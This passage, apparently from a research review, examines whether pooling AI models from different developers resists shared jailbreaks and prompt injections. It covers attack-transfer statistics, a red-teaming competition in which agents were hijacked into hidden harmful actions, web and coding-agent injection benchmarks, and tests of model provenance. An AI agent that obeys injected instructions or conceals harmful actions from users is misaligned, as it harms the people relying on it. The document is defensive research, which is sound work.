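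But the advantage of changing developers shrank or vanished when the attacker had trained on a mix of models. That attacker did better against GPT-4o than the one trained on OpenAI's open model, and better against Gemini 2.5 Pro than the one trained on Google's open model. Defenders therefore take a considerable risk if they assume an attacker has trained on only one family of models. However, these figures may overstate common-mode failure as defined here, because an attacker that reacts to its target's replies may not send the same text to every model.

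Transfer to closed models has varied widely between attack methods. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks prepared on a Qwen model succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 21% of cases on average, well below the rates for several open models from other families. The paper suggests that filters around the model, its size or its safety training might explain this. In contrast, *ContextualJailbreak* reports high transfer from one open model to leading closed ones. A low rate like Claude's therefore can't show that switching developers provided the protection. The protection might fail against another attack, or it might come from a filter that the developer could put around any model.

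Image attacks still transfer poorly. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three attack methods, all prepared on a small Qwen model, against two commercial systems. GPT-5 gave a harmful response to 24% of requests without an attack and to 26% with the most successful one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 30% without an attack and at most 20% with one. Because the rate without an attack was higher, the 20% is not evidence that the attacks transferred.

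All the closed models named in these studies came out in 2025 or earlier. The studies' results are a reason to test newer models, but they don't reliably predict how those models will behave.

### Similarity compared with the developer's name

A similarity score is worth calculating only if it predicts more than the developer's name does. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) compared these two predictors on 82 models from 24 providers. They sent every model the same prompts, converted the responses into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured the distance between the models' average responses. This method requires no access to weights, so it works on closed models.

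They first used the distances to predict how often jailbreaks would succeed against a model they had set aside. In most of their tests, averaging the success rates for its five nearest neighbours gave a more accurate prediction than averaging those for other models from its provider. Harmless prompts worked about as well as a typical category of harmful ones, which supports Angell and colleagues' decision to use harmless ones.

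Similarity mattered less once the researchers had tested the model directly. They combined the neighbours' results with the model's own responses to a few attacks and computed the best weighting. The neighbours' share of the weight fell from 83% with one prompt to 16% with 50. A buyer could likewise use similarity as a first guess and replace it with test results as soon as possible.

Helm and colleagues also compared ways of sharing a defence. For each of 23 models, they looked for the example refusal that most reduced jailbreaks when placed before the user's prompt, then tried these examples on other models. For the 30 targets that allowed a comparison, using the example from the nearest model reduced the attack success rate by 32.7 percentage points. Using one from a model by the same provider reduced it by 28.6 points, which was no better than using one from a model chosen at random.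 When they judged the responses with a language model instead of a list of refusal phrases, the gap between the nearest model and the same provider shrank to 0.9 points.

This is evidence against using developer names to judge how models respond to attacks, but it doesn't measure whether the same attacks work on different models. Two models could each be vulnerable to 30% of jailbreaks without sharing any, and the prediction would still count as perfect in Helm and colleagues' first test. A more relevant study would try the same attacks on many pairs of models, A and B, and compare how well their similarity, their developers' names and B's ordinary attack success rate predict the transfer rate from A to B.

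Researchers have made more progress predicting jailbreak transfer between models that share a base. *One Leak Away* (2025) used a base model's internal representations to predict which jailbreaks would transfer to a fine-tuned version that was not used to build the predictor. The predictions were right about 75% of the time or more. This could help a defender decide which attacks to test first, but a defender who wants a diverse pool of models already has reason to avoid combining two products built on the same base.

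### Do the results show that safeguards must be outside the model?

Angell and colleagues argue that an attacker can distil a copy of any model from its harmless answers and use the copy to prepare attacks, and that stronger safety training can't fix this. They conclude that developers should put more effort into safeguards outside the model, such as separate classifiers that check its inputs and outputs.

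The recommendation is sensible, but the experiment does not establish it. It didn't compare models with weaker and stronger safety training or test any outside safeguard. Attacks prepared on a copy can only succeed if the original has weaknesses, so better training could still reduce the number an attacker can find. The student that became more resistant after learning from Llama also shows that similarity can spread good behaviour.

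An outside classifier is usually a model too, and it may share weaknesses with the model it protects. Meta built its safety filter Llama Guard, for example, by fine-tuning a Llama model. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* that Llama Guard 2, when given only the prompt, caught 71.6% of the jailbreaks that one automated method had produced for a large Llama model. Their test doesn't show whether the common ancestry caused any of the misses. But if shared representations help jailbreaks transfer between chatbots, there is no obvious reason they wouldn't also help jailbreaks get past filters.

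Cai and colleagues use jailbreak transfer to detect attacks. Their system sends a prompt to several small models, then gives a filter both the prompt and the models' draft answers. If a jailbreak meant for the large model also works on the small ones, the filter can detect it from their harmful drafts. Compared with checking the prompt alone, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks by an average of 32.4%, though the gain varied widely. The system still handled 98% of harmless prompts correctly. The method depends on the models sharing weaknesses, so it would be less effective against an attack that works only on the large model.

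The better argument for an outside safeguard is that an attacker has to get past two barriers instead of one. How much this helps depends on how often the same prompt defeats both, which is the second factor in the identity for joint failure. Alotaibi and Ahmed's detector blocked none of the prompts designed to evade it, so an adaptive attacker may defeat both barriers fairly often. The safeguard also protects only an organisation that controls access to the model. Angell and the audience agreed that anyone who downloads an open model can remove the classifier.

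## Testing whether changing developers stops prompt injections

The previous section's evidence came from jailbreaks, which exploit a different weakness from prompt injections. Most tests of prompt injection use agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending an email, clicking a button on a web page or running a program. Two of these tests, one based on a public competition and the other on copies of popular websites, ran the same injections on models from several developers, so transfer rates can be calculated from their results.

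### A competition to hijack 13 models

In March 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published the results of a three-week competition to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 tasks that involved using software tools, writing code or operating a computer through its screen. In one task, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of one marketing email and has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it.

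The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, not counting duplicates, and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 37 tasks used in the two main rounds, and Opus 4.5 on 13 of them.

These rates are better for comparing models than for predicting how often real attacks succeed. Participants could read the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker usually has to guess. Gray Swan also asked developers to switch off the filters they normally put around their models. Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best, but this is less worrying because the website hid the models' names and shuffled their labels for each participant.

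Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training mattered more to how often attacks succeeded than its general ability did. They compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and found a weak correlation (−0.31) that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85%, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Anthropic's three models all had attack success rates of 1.3% or less.

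With only 13 models, a correlation has to be large to stand out from chance, so this doesn't show that ability is irrelevant. The evidence about families is also limited, because only Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon had more than one model in the competition. Robustness can also change quickly within a family, so a developer's name is at best a rough guide to how robust its next model will be. When the researchers later ran a fixed set of attacks on two generations of Gemini, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

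### Attacks that broke the most robust model

To measure transfer, the researchers took 2,679 of the successful attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and task. They ran these on the original 13 models and two others.

| Attacks that first broke | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on the other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% when repeated | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 12% | Up to 69% |
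| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | More than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which contributed to the analysis, notes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attacks that worked on robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, "but not the other way around". Dziemian and colleagues suggest that getting past strong safety training requires exploiting something basic about how models follow instructions, while weaker models are also vulnerable to simpler attacks.

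Sharing a developer explains little of this pattern. Among attacks on other models, only those on Sonnet 4.5 worked on Opus 4.5 more than 10% of the time. Attacks on Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's third model, worked less than 10% of the time. Attacks on Sonnet may have worked better because Sonnet was harder to break than Haiku. Sharing a developer could still have a smaller effect, since attacks on Haiku may have worked on Opus slightly more often than attacks on OpenAI's models did.

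The range of 44–81% is less certain than the size of the competition suggests. Only 44 of the attacks in the sample had broken Opus 4.5, compared with 344 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if those 44 were independent, a measured rate of 44% would be compatible with a true rate of about 30% to 59%. They probably weren't independent, because the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of all activity.

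The 44 attacks also came from the minority of tasks where anyone had successfully attacked Opus. If those tasks were easy to attack on any model, the attacks would transfer to every other model more often for that reason alone. Participants could also reuse attacks across models, so some of the attacks may have been tried on Opus because they had already worked on another model.

Chance variation between runs, by contrast, lowers every measured transfer rate. When the researchers repeated attacks on the Claude and GPT models where they had originally worked, at least half, but not all, succeeded again. Even a 44% success rate on another developer's model is high compared with that.

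Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, a post for Gray Swan, concludes that an attacker who cracks the most robust model can probably crack every other model. The transfer rates don't establish this, because each one covers only one target model. The lowest rate is 44%, so the share of these attacks that broke every model could be anywhere from zero to 44%.

Some attacks worked on many models and tasks, though. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded on nine models and 21 of the 41 tasks. The wording varied slightly, so this doesn't prove that one text worked on all nine, but an attacker would have had to rewrite very little. Other attacks were much more limited. Gray Swan released 95 that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL but on none of the closed models.

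### What TRAP's transfer rates mean

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on copies of six websites, including Gmail and Amazon. It combined 18 ordinary tasks with 35 injections to make 630 tests, and ran each test on six models. Each injection was designed to persuade the agent to click a button or link to a site controlled by the attacker, and one click counted as a successful attack.

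They define transfer the same way as the transfer rate used here. Injections that worked on GPT-5 transferred to the other models at an average rate of 82.5%, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the transfer rates to and from GPT-5, with some counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Successful injections out of 630 | Transfer from GPT-5 | Transfer to GPT-5 |
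|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 73.8% | 56.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 90.0% | 56.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 171 | 81.2% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 78.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 88.8% | 26.0% |

In the competition, people searched for attacks that would break a model. In TRAP, the researchers fixed the injections in advance and did not adapt them to any model. A transfer rate in TRAP therefore measures only how far two lists of failures overlap, and much of the gap between 82.5% and 39.1% is arithmetic. Injections succeeded 80 times on GPT-5 and 273 times on DeepSeek-R1, with 71 successes in common. Dividing 71 by 80 gives a transfer rate of 88.8%, and dividing it by 273 gives 26.0%. Whenever two models take the same tests, the ratio of their transfer rates depends only on how often each one fails:

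T(A→B) / T(B→A) = P(B fails) / P(A fails)

DeepSeek-R1 failed so often that its average could not have exceeded 49.5%, even if every injection that worked on any other model had also worked on it.

The size of the overlap is more informative than the difference between the two directions. If GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had failed independently, they would have shared about 35 failures, half the actual number. Some of the excess comes from the tests. Buttons worked far better than links on every model, and 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures involved buttons. If half the tests used buttons, as the design implies, this difference alone would raise the expected overlap to about 47. Other differences between the tests, such as where the injection appeared on the page, could explain some of the remaining 24 shared failures.

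TRAP includes only one pair of models from the same developer, and its results don't suggest that changing developers helps. Of the injections that worked on OpenAI's GPT-5, 81.2% also worked on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 90.0% also worked on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, even though Claude was more robust overall. The difference is only seven injections, and one pair is too few to tell whether changing developers helps.

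### The robustness ladder

Both studies suggest that models can be roughly ranked by robustness. If the ranking were perfect, an attack that broke one model would also break every less robust model. An attack that broke the most robust model would therefore break all the others, and a model's developer would matter only as a clue to its rank.

Real models do not fit this exactly. Nine of the injections that worked on GPT-5 failed on DeepSeek-R1, the most vulnerable model in TRAP. *ContextualJailbreak* found that the one-way transfer of jailbreaks described earlier did not strictly follow model size.

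A symmetric similarity score gives one number for both directions, so it hides whether attacks transfer more often one way than the other. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 have a Jaccard similarity of 0.25, because 71 injections worked on both and 282 worked on at least one. A hypothetical model as robust as GPT-5 would also score 0.25 against it if 40% of the attacks that worked on each model also worked on the other. An organisation using this score to choose a backup for GPT-5 would rate the two candidates equally, even though the hypothetical model would resist 60% of the injections that break GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 would resist only 11%.

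As with software flaws, the effective number is better when calculated from the transfer rates in each direction. If GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 split the work equally, they count as 1.30 models by this method, compared with 1.60 using the Jaccard score. But the effective number doesn't show which model is the better backup for the other, so a buyer also needs to see the separate rates.

The TRAP results also show how a weaker second model can add exposure. The next table pairs GPT-5 with each of the other models.

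| Models used | Injections that work on every model used | Injections that work on at least one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 80 (12.7%) | 80 (12.7%) |
| GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick | 59 (9.4%) | 125 (19.8%) |
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 72 (11.4%) | 136 (21.6%) |
| GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B | 65 (10.3%) | 186 (29.5%) |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63 (10.0%) | 209 (33.2%) |
| GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 | 71 (11.3%) | 282 (44.8%) |

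Adding a second model reduces the number of injections that work on every model from 80 to between 59 and 72, but raises the number that work on at least one to between 125 and 282. The pair with both models from OpenAI falls in the middle of the first range. Llama 4 Maverick seems to be the best second model, but it completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks, so some injections may have failed only because the agent got stuck before clicking anything.

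An organisation that runs GPT-5 and adds DeepSeek-R1 thus gains protection against nine of the injections but becomes exposed to 202 that GPT-5 would have resisted. The harm from that exposure depends on what DeepSeek-R1 can access.

An organisation that starts with DeepSeek-R1 gains much more from the same pair. If it adds GPT-5 and acts only when both models agree, successful injections fall from 273 to 71. But switching to GPT-5 alone would reduce them to 80, so nearly all of the benefit comes from GPT-5's robustness rather than from variety.

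### Transfer between coding agents

TRAP used injections of one general type, all aimed at getting a click. Studies of coding agents show that transfer between the same models can vary greatly with the kind of attack.

*Usability as a Weapon* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested feature requests that lead a model to write insecure code. An outsider might submit such a request to a software project, and this resembles prompt injection because the project's developer passes a stranger's text to the model. The paper compared four models on 33 programming tasks that all four had originally solved securely.

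Requests that put convenience ahead of security transferred from DeepSeek-V3.2 to each of the other models more than 87% of the time. Requests that only added constraints, such as simpler or faster code, transferred from DeepSeek between 5% and 15.8% of the time. The high rate is not very surprising, since a model that relaxes security on request is arguably doing what the user asked. But a buyer who tested only one kind of request would conclude either that changing developers was useless or that it worked very well, depending on which kind they tested.

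Other attacks also differ in how well they transfer between models. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) examined attacks hidden in "skills", the packages of instructions an agent loads for a particular job. Its own method transferred at rates of 79% to 97%, while the results of two older methods varied considerably. *SEAL* (2026) tested two types of attack through an agent's tools. One remained effective on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5, while the other transferred less well. Attacks prepared on a Qwen model also transferred well to Llama models, but those prepared on Llama transferred less well to Qwen. Llama was generally the more vulnerable family, which fits the ladder.

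An attack can work better on a new model than on the one used to prepare it. *NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) renamed variables in public code to make an agent completing the code more likely to choose an insecure method. The attack planted no instructions, so it is not a prompt injection as defined here, but it reaches the agent the same way. The researchers prepared altered files with one model and tried them on others in three coding agents. Of 261 pairings, the files caused the intended flaw at least once in 171 and were more effective than on the source model in 68.

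In the coding agent Codex, for example, files prepared with GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 10% of the time on that model, 85% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and never on three others. Success rates also varied widely between models from the same developer. In another agent, files prepared with a small Qwen model succeeded 20% of the time on that model and 100% on a much larger Qwen model.

These results are less surprising given that the researchers stopped altering a file once it had worked in a single trial, so they did not select for a high success rate on the source model. If that model resists most attempts, other models can easily resist fewer. Chance probably contributed too, because some of the percentages appear to come from only 10 or 20 attempts.

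*Trust Me, Import This* (2026) concludes that the threat from malicious skills "cannot be mitigated by model diversity alone". This may well be right, but much of its evidence comes from versions of one Qwen coding model, where transfer often exceeded 80%. That is weak evidence about the effect of changing developers. Attacks succeeded less often on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, but the paper attributes this to Phi's general resistance, since even attacks prepared on Phi worked only about 35% of the time.

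The software around a model can also greatly affect how often injections succeed. *CARI* (2026) tried the same injections on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two coding agents. The injections succeeded 98.0% of the time in mini-swe-agent and 58.7% of the time in Anthropic's Claude Code, where some worked every time and others never did.

*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) developed an attack on one agent program and found that it had an average success rate of 72% on others. Claude Code was the most resistant, with attack success rates of 31% to 59%. A company that compares two developers' finished products is therefore comparing their agent software as well as their models.

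Attackers also do not need to rely on fixed texts. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an automated attacker on GPT-5.6 Terra. It then succeeded within ten attempts in 22% to 95% of test cases on six other models.

### Newer models and changing rankings

Developers have since replaced the models in the competition and TRAP, but the newer models still differ widely in robustness. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) puts the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts at 2.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures come from a test by Gray Swan, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

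OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 models did worse, at 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. The gap is much larger between Sol and Luna than between Sol and Muse Spark, so switching models within one developer can change the risk more than switching developers.

The ranking also depends on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect injections in OpenAI's own tests had average success rates of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The order was the reverse in Gray Swan's test. A buyer who wants the more robust of two models therefore needs results for the kinds of attack its agents will face.

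These newer results are success rates for individual models, so they don't show whether the same injections work on more than one model. They also go out of date quickly. Anthropic has already described a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

Progress on a benchmark may also overstate progress against new attacks. Gray Swan gives participating developers the attacks that worked on their own models and on open-weight ones, so they can train better defences. A model trained on those attacks may become more resistant to similar attacks than to different ones. Transfer rates measured with old attacks could then fall even if an attacker could still find new ones that work on several developers' models.

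## Finding shared data, teachers and fine-tuning behind different brands

Using models from different developers protects against shared attacks only if the models don't share the weaknesses those attacks exploit. Models can end up with the same weaknesses if they are pretrained on much the same text, built on the same base model, or fine-tuned on material from the same source, such as a public collection of refusals or, in distillation, the outputs of one teacher model. A buyer can look for all these links, but some are much easier to find than others.

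| Common origin | What documents may show | What a test may show |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Often only a general description | Little, unless the tester has both datasets |
| Base model | Its name, in a model card or licence notice | Strong evidence of descent, given enough access |
| Teacher or fine-tuning data | Named datasets, for some open models | Unusually similar outputs, which may have other causes |

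### What model cards and licences reveal

On Hugging Face, a model card, the documentation a developer publishes with a model, can include a tag naming the base model. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) used these tags to trace the descendants of 16,977 models with known security problems, such as files that can run malicious code when loaded. It found 419 fine-tuned descendants. One small text classifier had 24, but only some of them had its unsafe file format. A flaw in a base model is therefore a reason to check its descendants, but it doesn't prove that they have the flaw too.

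A missing tag proves nothing, because uploaders may leave it out. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research that found dependencies between language models are often implicit and poorly tracked.

Licences can help reveal a shared origin. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires anyone who distributes a model built with Llama, or trained on its outputs, to start the new model's name with "Llama". The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers many of Alibaba's Qwen models, has no such rule. A company that offers an Apache-licensed model only as an online service doesn't have to mention the original.

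Model cards sometimes show that two brands have the same base. NVIDIA, for example, states in its model cards that it built its Nemotron-Cascade models on Alibaba's Qwen3 base models. Teacher models are harder to identify. The terms of leading US developers restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, so a company that has broken those terms has a reason not to name the teacher.

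Even an accurate model card doesn't show which model answers a particular request. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused Chinese labs of forwarding customers' prompts to Claude and presenting its answers as their own. If the allegation is true, a customer who bought one of these services as a backup for Claude was sometimes getting Claude's answers from the backup too.

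### Statistical tests of descent

The most direct test compares the models' weights. The order of the units inside a neural network is arbitrary, so a tester can shuffle them to create many equivalent copies of a model. If two developers trained their models separately, the original models should be no more similar to each other than one is to shuffled copies of the other. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) used this approach to confirm that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, descends from Meta's Llama 2 70B. The test can also detect a model made by removing parts of another. It would probably miss distillation, because a student model trained on a teacher's text doesn't inherit the teacher's weights.

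Other tests compare outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether a suspected descendant's answers match those of the supposed parent more often than unrelated models' answers do. The test needs the unrelated models as controls because two models can give the same answer by coincidence. By a similar standard, the almost identical wrong answers from Google's and Writer's models are very suspicious. But a shared teacher or fine-tuning dataset could also produce unusually high agreement, so this kind of test can't always identify the cause.

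The order in which a model saw its training data can show whether it descends from another model or was only trained on the same data. Models tend to remember text from late in training better than earlier text. If a suspect model remembers text in the same pattern as a known base model, it probably descends from that training run. A model trained on the same documents in a different random order should not show this pattern. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tested this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models. In all but six cases, the match was so close that chance would produce it at most about once in 100 million tests. The method requires knowing the original training order, which few commercial developers publish.

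*Stemma* (2026) suits closed products better because it needs only text from the suspect model, though the tester still needs the known model's probabilities for each next word or word fragment. The method also assumes that the provider hasn't altered the service to evade the test, so a company determined to hide its model's origin could be the hardest to identify.

These tests require a suspected ancestor model to compare against. A buyer with two closed products can test each against likely open base models, but a negative result rules out only the candidates tested.

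### Do shared data and base models cause shared failures?

A common origin matters here only if it makes models fail on the same inputs. *Picking on the Same Person*, by Bommasani and colleagues, tested this for ordinary errors. It compared how often every model failed the same person with how often that would happen if the failures were independent:

H = P(all models fail) / (the product of their individual failure rates)

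H is 1 if the models fail independently. In the first numerical example above, models A and B failed together on 15% of attacks, compared with the 5% expected under independence, so H is 3.

To test the effect of shared data, the researchers trained simple models on records such as German credit files and US census responses. Some groups of models learned from the same people's records, and others from separate samples of the same dataset. Using the same records generally, though not always, led to more joint failures, even though the models' individual error rates were nearly identical.

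Sharing a base model had mixed effects on how often models failed together. In one experiment, models had to detect earrings or necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Models trained from scratch failed together more often than models all built on the same image model, CLIP. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the models trained from scratch all learned quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader pretraining reduced this problem.

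The adaptation method also mattered. In tests on text, models failed together most often when the researchers left the shared base model unchanged and trained only a final layer. But a method that left 99.92% of the base model's weights unchanged led to about as many joint failures as one that adjusted all of them, so the proportion of shared weights would be a poor similarity score.

Later papers can make these findings sound more uniform than they were. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites the work to support the idea that shared components increase joint failures, including when different organisations use the same foundation model, but does not mention the mixed results for base models.

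For jailbreaks, Chang and colleagues' experiment with small research models gives better evidence that a shared base matters.

Hardly any research isolates the effect of pretraining data on attack transfer. Chang and colleagues' study comes closest and found only a small effect among models from separate pretraining runs. The true effect could be larger, because some datasets counted as different may have contained many of the same documents, and the safety data the models shared could have hidden other differences.

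A better experiment would pretrain larger models on datasets with known overlap, give each different safety training and try the same attacks on all of them. Outsiders can't reconstruct this experiment from commercial products. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of nine commercial systems for text, images and speech, from companies including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. In every setting, the systems all failed together or all succeeded together more often than expected. But the researchers knew nothing about the underlying models or training data, so they couldn't say why.

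### Counting the attacks needed to break a pool

The most direct study of distillation and shared vulnerability is *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, published in October 2026. It introduces systemic adversarial robustness (SAR), which is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of a model pool, divided by the pool's size:

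SAR = k / M

Here M is the number of models and k is the smallest number of attacks needed. Suppose one attack breaks five of the eight models in a pool, another breaks the remaining three, and no single attack breaks all eight. SAR for the pool is then 2/8, or 0.25. If every model needed its own attack, SAR would be 1. The researchers calculate SAR for each harmful request and average the results.

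SAR depends on the share of models that must be broken. Breaking half of the eight models takes only the first attack, so SAR at that level is 1/8. If no collection of attacks can break the chosen share, the researchers set SAR to 1. A score of 1 for a whole pool can therefore mean that each model needs a separate attack or that at least one model resists every attack.

SAR depends on what each attack does to the whole pool, which a table of pairwise similarities doesn't show. But it doesn't measure how common successful attacks are. In the earlier example of two four-model pools with identical pairwise scores, eight attacks broke every model in one pool and 90 did so in the other. SAR would be 1/4 for both, because a single attack that breaks all four models is enough to produce that score. SAR is therefore more relevant to an attacker who can search for the best attack than to one who picks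 at random.

Finding the exact minimum is impractical for large pools, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a greedy estimate. Their program searches for an attack that breaks as many models as possible, removes those models and repeats the search on the rest. If a search breaks none of the remaining models, the program targets one model alone and drops it if that also fails. It stops when it has broken the chosen share of models or has none left to try.

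Choosing the best attack at each step can overstate the number of attacks needed. Suppose one attack breaks models 1, 2 and 3, another breaks 4, 5 and 6, and a third breaks 2, 3, 4 and 5. The greedy program picks the third attack first because it breaks the most models, then adds the other two to reach models 1 and 6. It reports three attacks, although the first two would have broken all six models.

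The paper proves a limit on this error:

estimated k ≤ (1 + ln τ / α) × true k

In this formula, τ is the number of models an attacker must break, and α measures how close each search comes to finding the best available attack. If every search is perfect, α is 1 and the estimate for eight models is at most about three times too high. In practice, nobody knows α, so a poor search can make a pool look much safer than it is.

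### Training several models on the same teacher's outputs

The researchers first tested the idea on 20 small models that recognise handwritten digits. They trained all 20 on 240,000 additional images labelled by one teacher model. Afterwards, breaking 85% of the models took substantially fewer attacks, although attacks on individual models succeeded about as often as before. This suggests that training on the same material can make models' weaknesses overlap even when each model remains as robust as before. But the teacher was 99.5% accurate on a standard test, so most of its labels were probably correct. Training all the models on the same images with the true labels might have had much the same effect.

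The experiments on language models used two larger pools, one with five Qwen models and a Llama model, and the other with eight models from five providers. The models trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and then on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Opus. The table gives the average number of attacks needed for each of 100 harmful requests. If the search never broke enough models in the pool, the request counts as needing one attack per model.

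| Pool and target | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After DeepSeek-R1, then Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, break all | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Six models, break at least half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Eight models, break all | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Eight models, break at least half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

The number of attacks needed to break every model fell by 47% in the smaller pool and 29% in the larger one. Most of the fall came after the Claude training in the smaller pool and after the DeepSeek training in the larger one, so neither teacher was consistently worse.

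In a third pool, of ten small language models, training on DeepSeek-R1 outputs lowered SAR at 85% coverage by 15.0%, while average individual robustness fell by only 5.3%. SAR also began to fall earlier in training. The researchers conclude that SAR is a more sensitive warning sign of risk to the whole pool than individual attack success rates.

The larger pool included models from five providers, but it was probably less diverse than that makes it seem. The appendix lists eight models that match the pool's description, including three Qwen3 models and two Nemotron-Cascade models that NVIDIA built on Qwen3. So more than half of the pool may have had closely related bases before any distillation.

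### Did the shared teacher cause the change?

The results fit the idea that students of one teacher acquire the same weaknesses, but fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards without giving models anything new in common. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which fine-tuning on a narrow task made language models behave badly in many other situations. If further training made each of the eight original models less likely to refuse, attacks that work on several of them would be easier to find, regardless of the teacher.

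The scoring method counts a model that complies with the original harmful request as broken without using up an attack, so fine-tuning that makes models comply more readily can directly lower the attack count. Weakening one especially robust model can also have a large effect. For example, if one attack breaks seven models and nothing breaks the eighth, SAR for the whole pool is 1. If the eighth then stops refusing altogether, SAR falls to 1/8, although the other seven have not changed.

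SAR fell more than individual robustness, but that doesn't rule out this explanation either. Suppose one attack breaks eight of ten models and nothing breaks the other two. Average individual robustness is 20%, and SAR at 85% coverage is 1. Fine-tuning then makes one of the two robust models vulnerable, on a tenth of requests, to an attack that works only on that model. Average individual robustness falls to 19%, a relative drop of 5%, while SAR falls by 8%, to 0.92. SAR falls more even though no attack breaks more models than the first one did.

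The appendix describes six models that match the six-model pool as base models without safety training. Base models continue text and may not answer a request. Training on DeepSeek-R1 outputs would have taught them to respond to instructions, which could produce more harmful answers even though they had no safeguards to lose.

A useful control would give each model the same amount of fine-tuning on outputs from a different teacher. If SAR fell just as far, the more likely explanation would be that the models had lost safeguards or changed how readily they answer. If SAR fell much less, that would be good evidence that sharing a teacher matters. The paper's main text doesn't report such a control.

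It is also unclear which models the researchers tested. According to the main results, there were small, medium and large pools, and the medium and large pools were both trained first on DeepSeek-R1 outputs and then on Claude Opus 4.6 outputs. The appendix instead describes a DeepSeek pool and an Opus pool, each with one teacher, and lists the Opus teacher as Claude Opus 4.5. The version is 4.6 in the abstract but 4.5 in the introduction. The introduction also refers to models that members of the public had trained on text "attributed to" Claude, which makes the teacher's identity less certain.

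The paper reports the same trend with other automated attack methods. However, one of these tests used 25 requests selected for the original models and 22 selected separately for their descendants, so the choice of requests could explain part of the change.

In Angell and colleagues' experiment, jailbreaks prepared on a student model worked on its teacher more often after distillation than before. This makes a shared-teacher effect more plausible, but the effect on two students of the same teacher could be different, and nobody has yet measured it separately from the general effects of fine-tuning.

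### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Experiments on "subliminal learning" show that filtering a teacher model's outputs before training a student on them can fail to remove the teacher's faults. As Nief and colleagues explain, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model to love a particular animal and then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They removed anything other than correctly formatted numbers and trained a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes gave the teacher's answer, although no animal had appeared in its training data.

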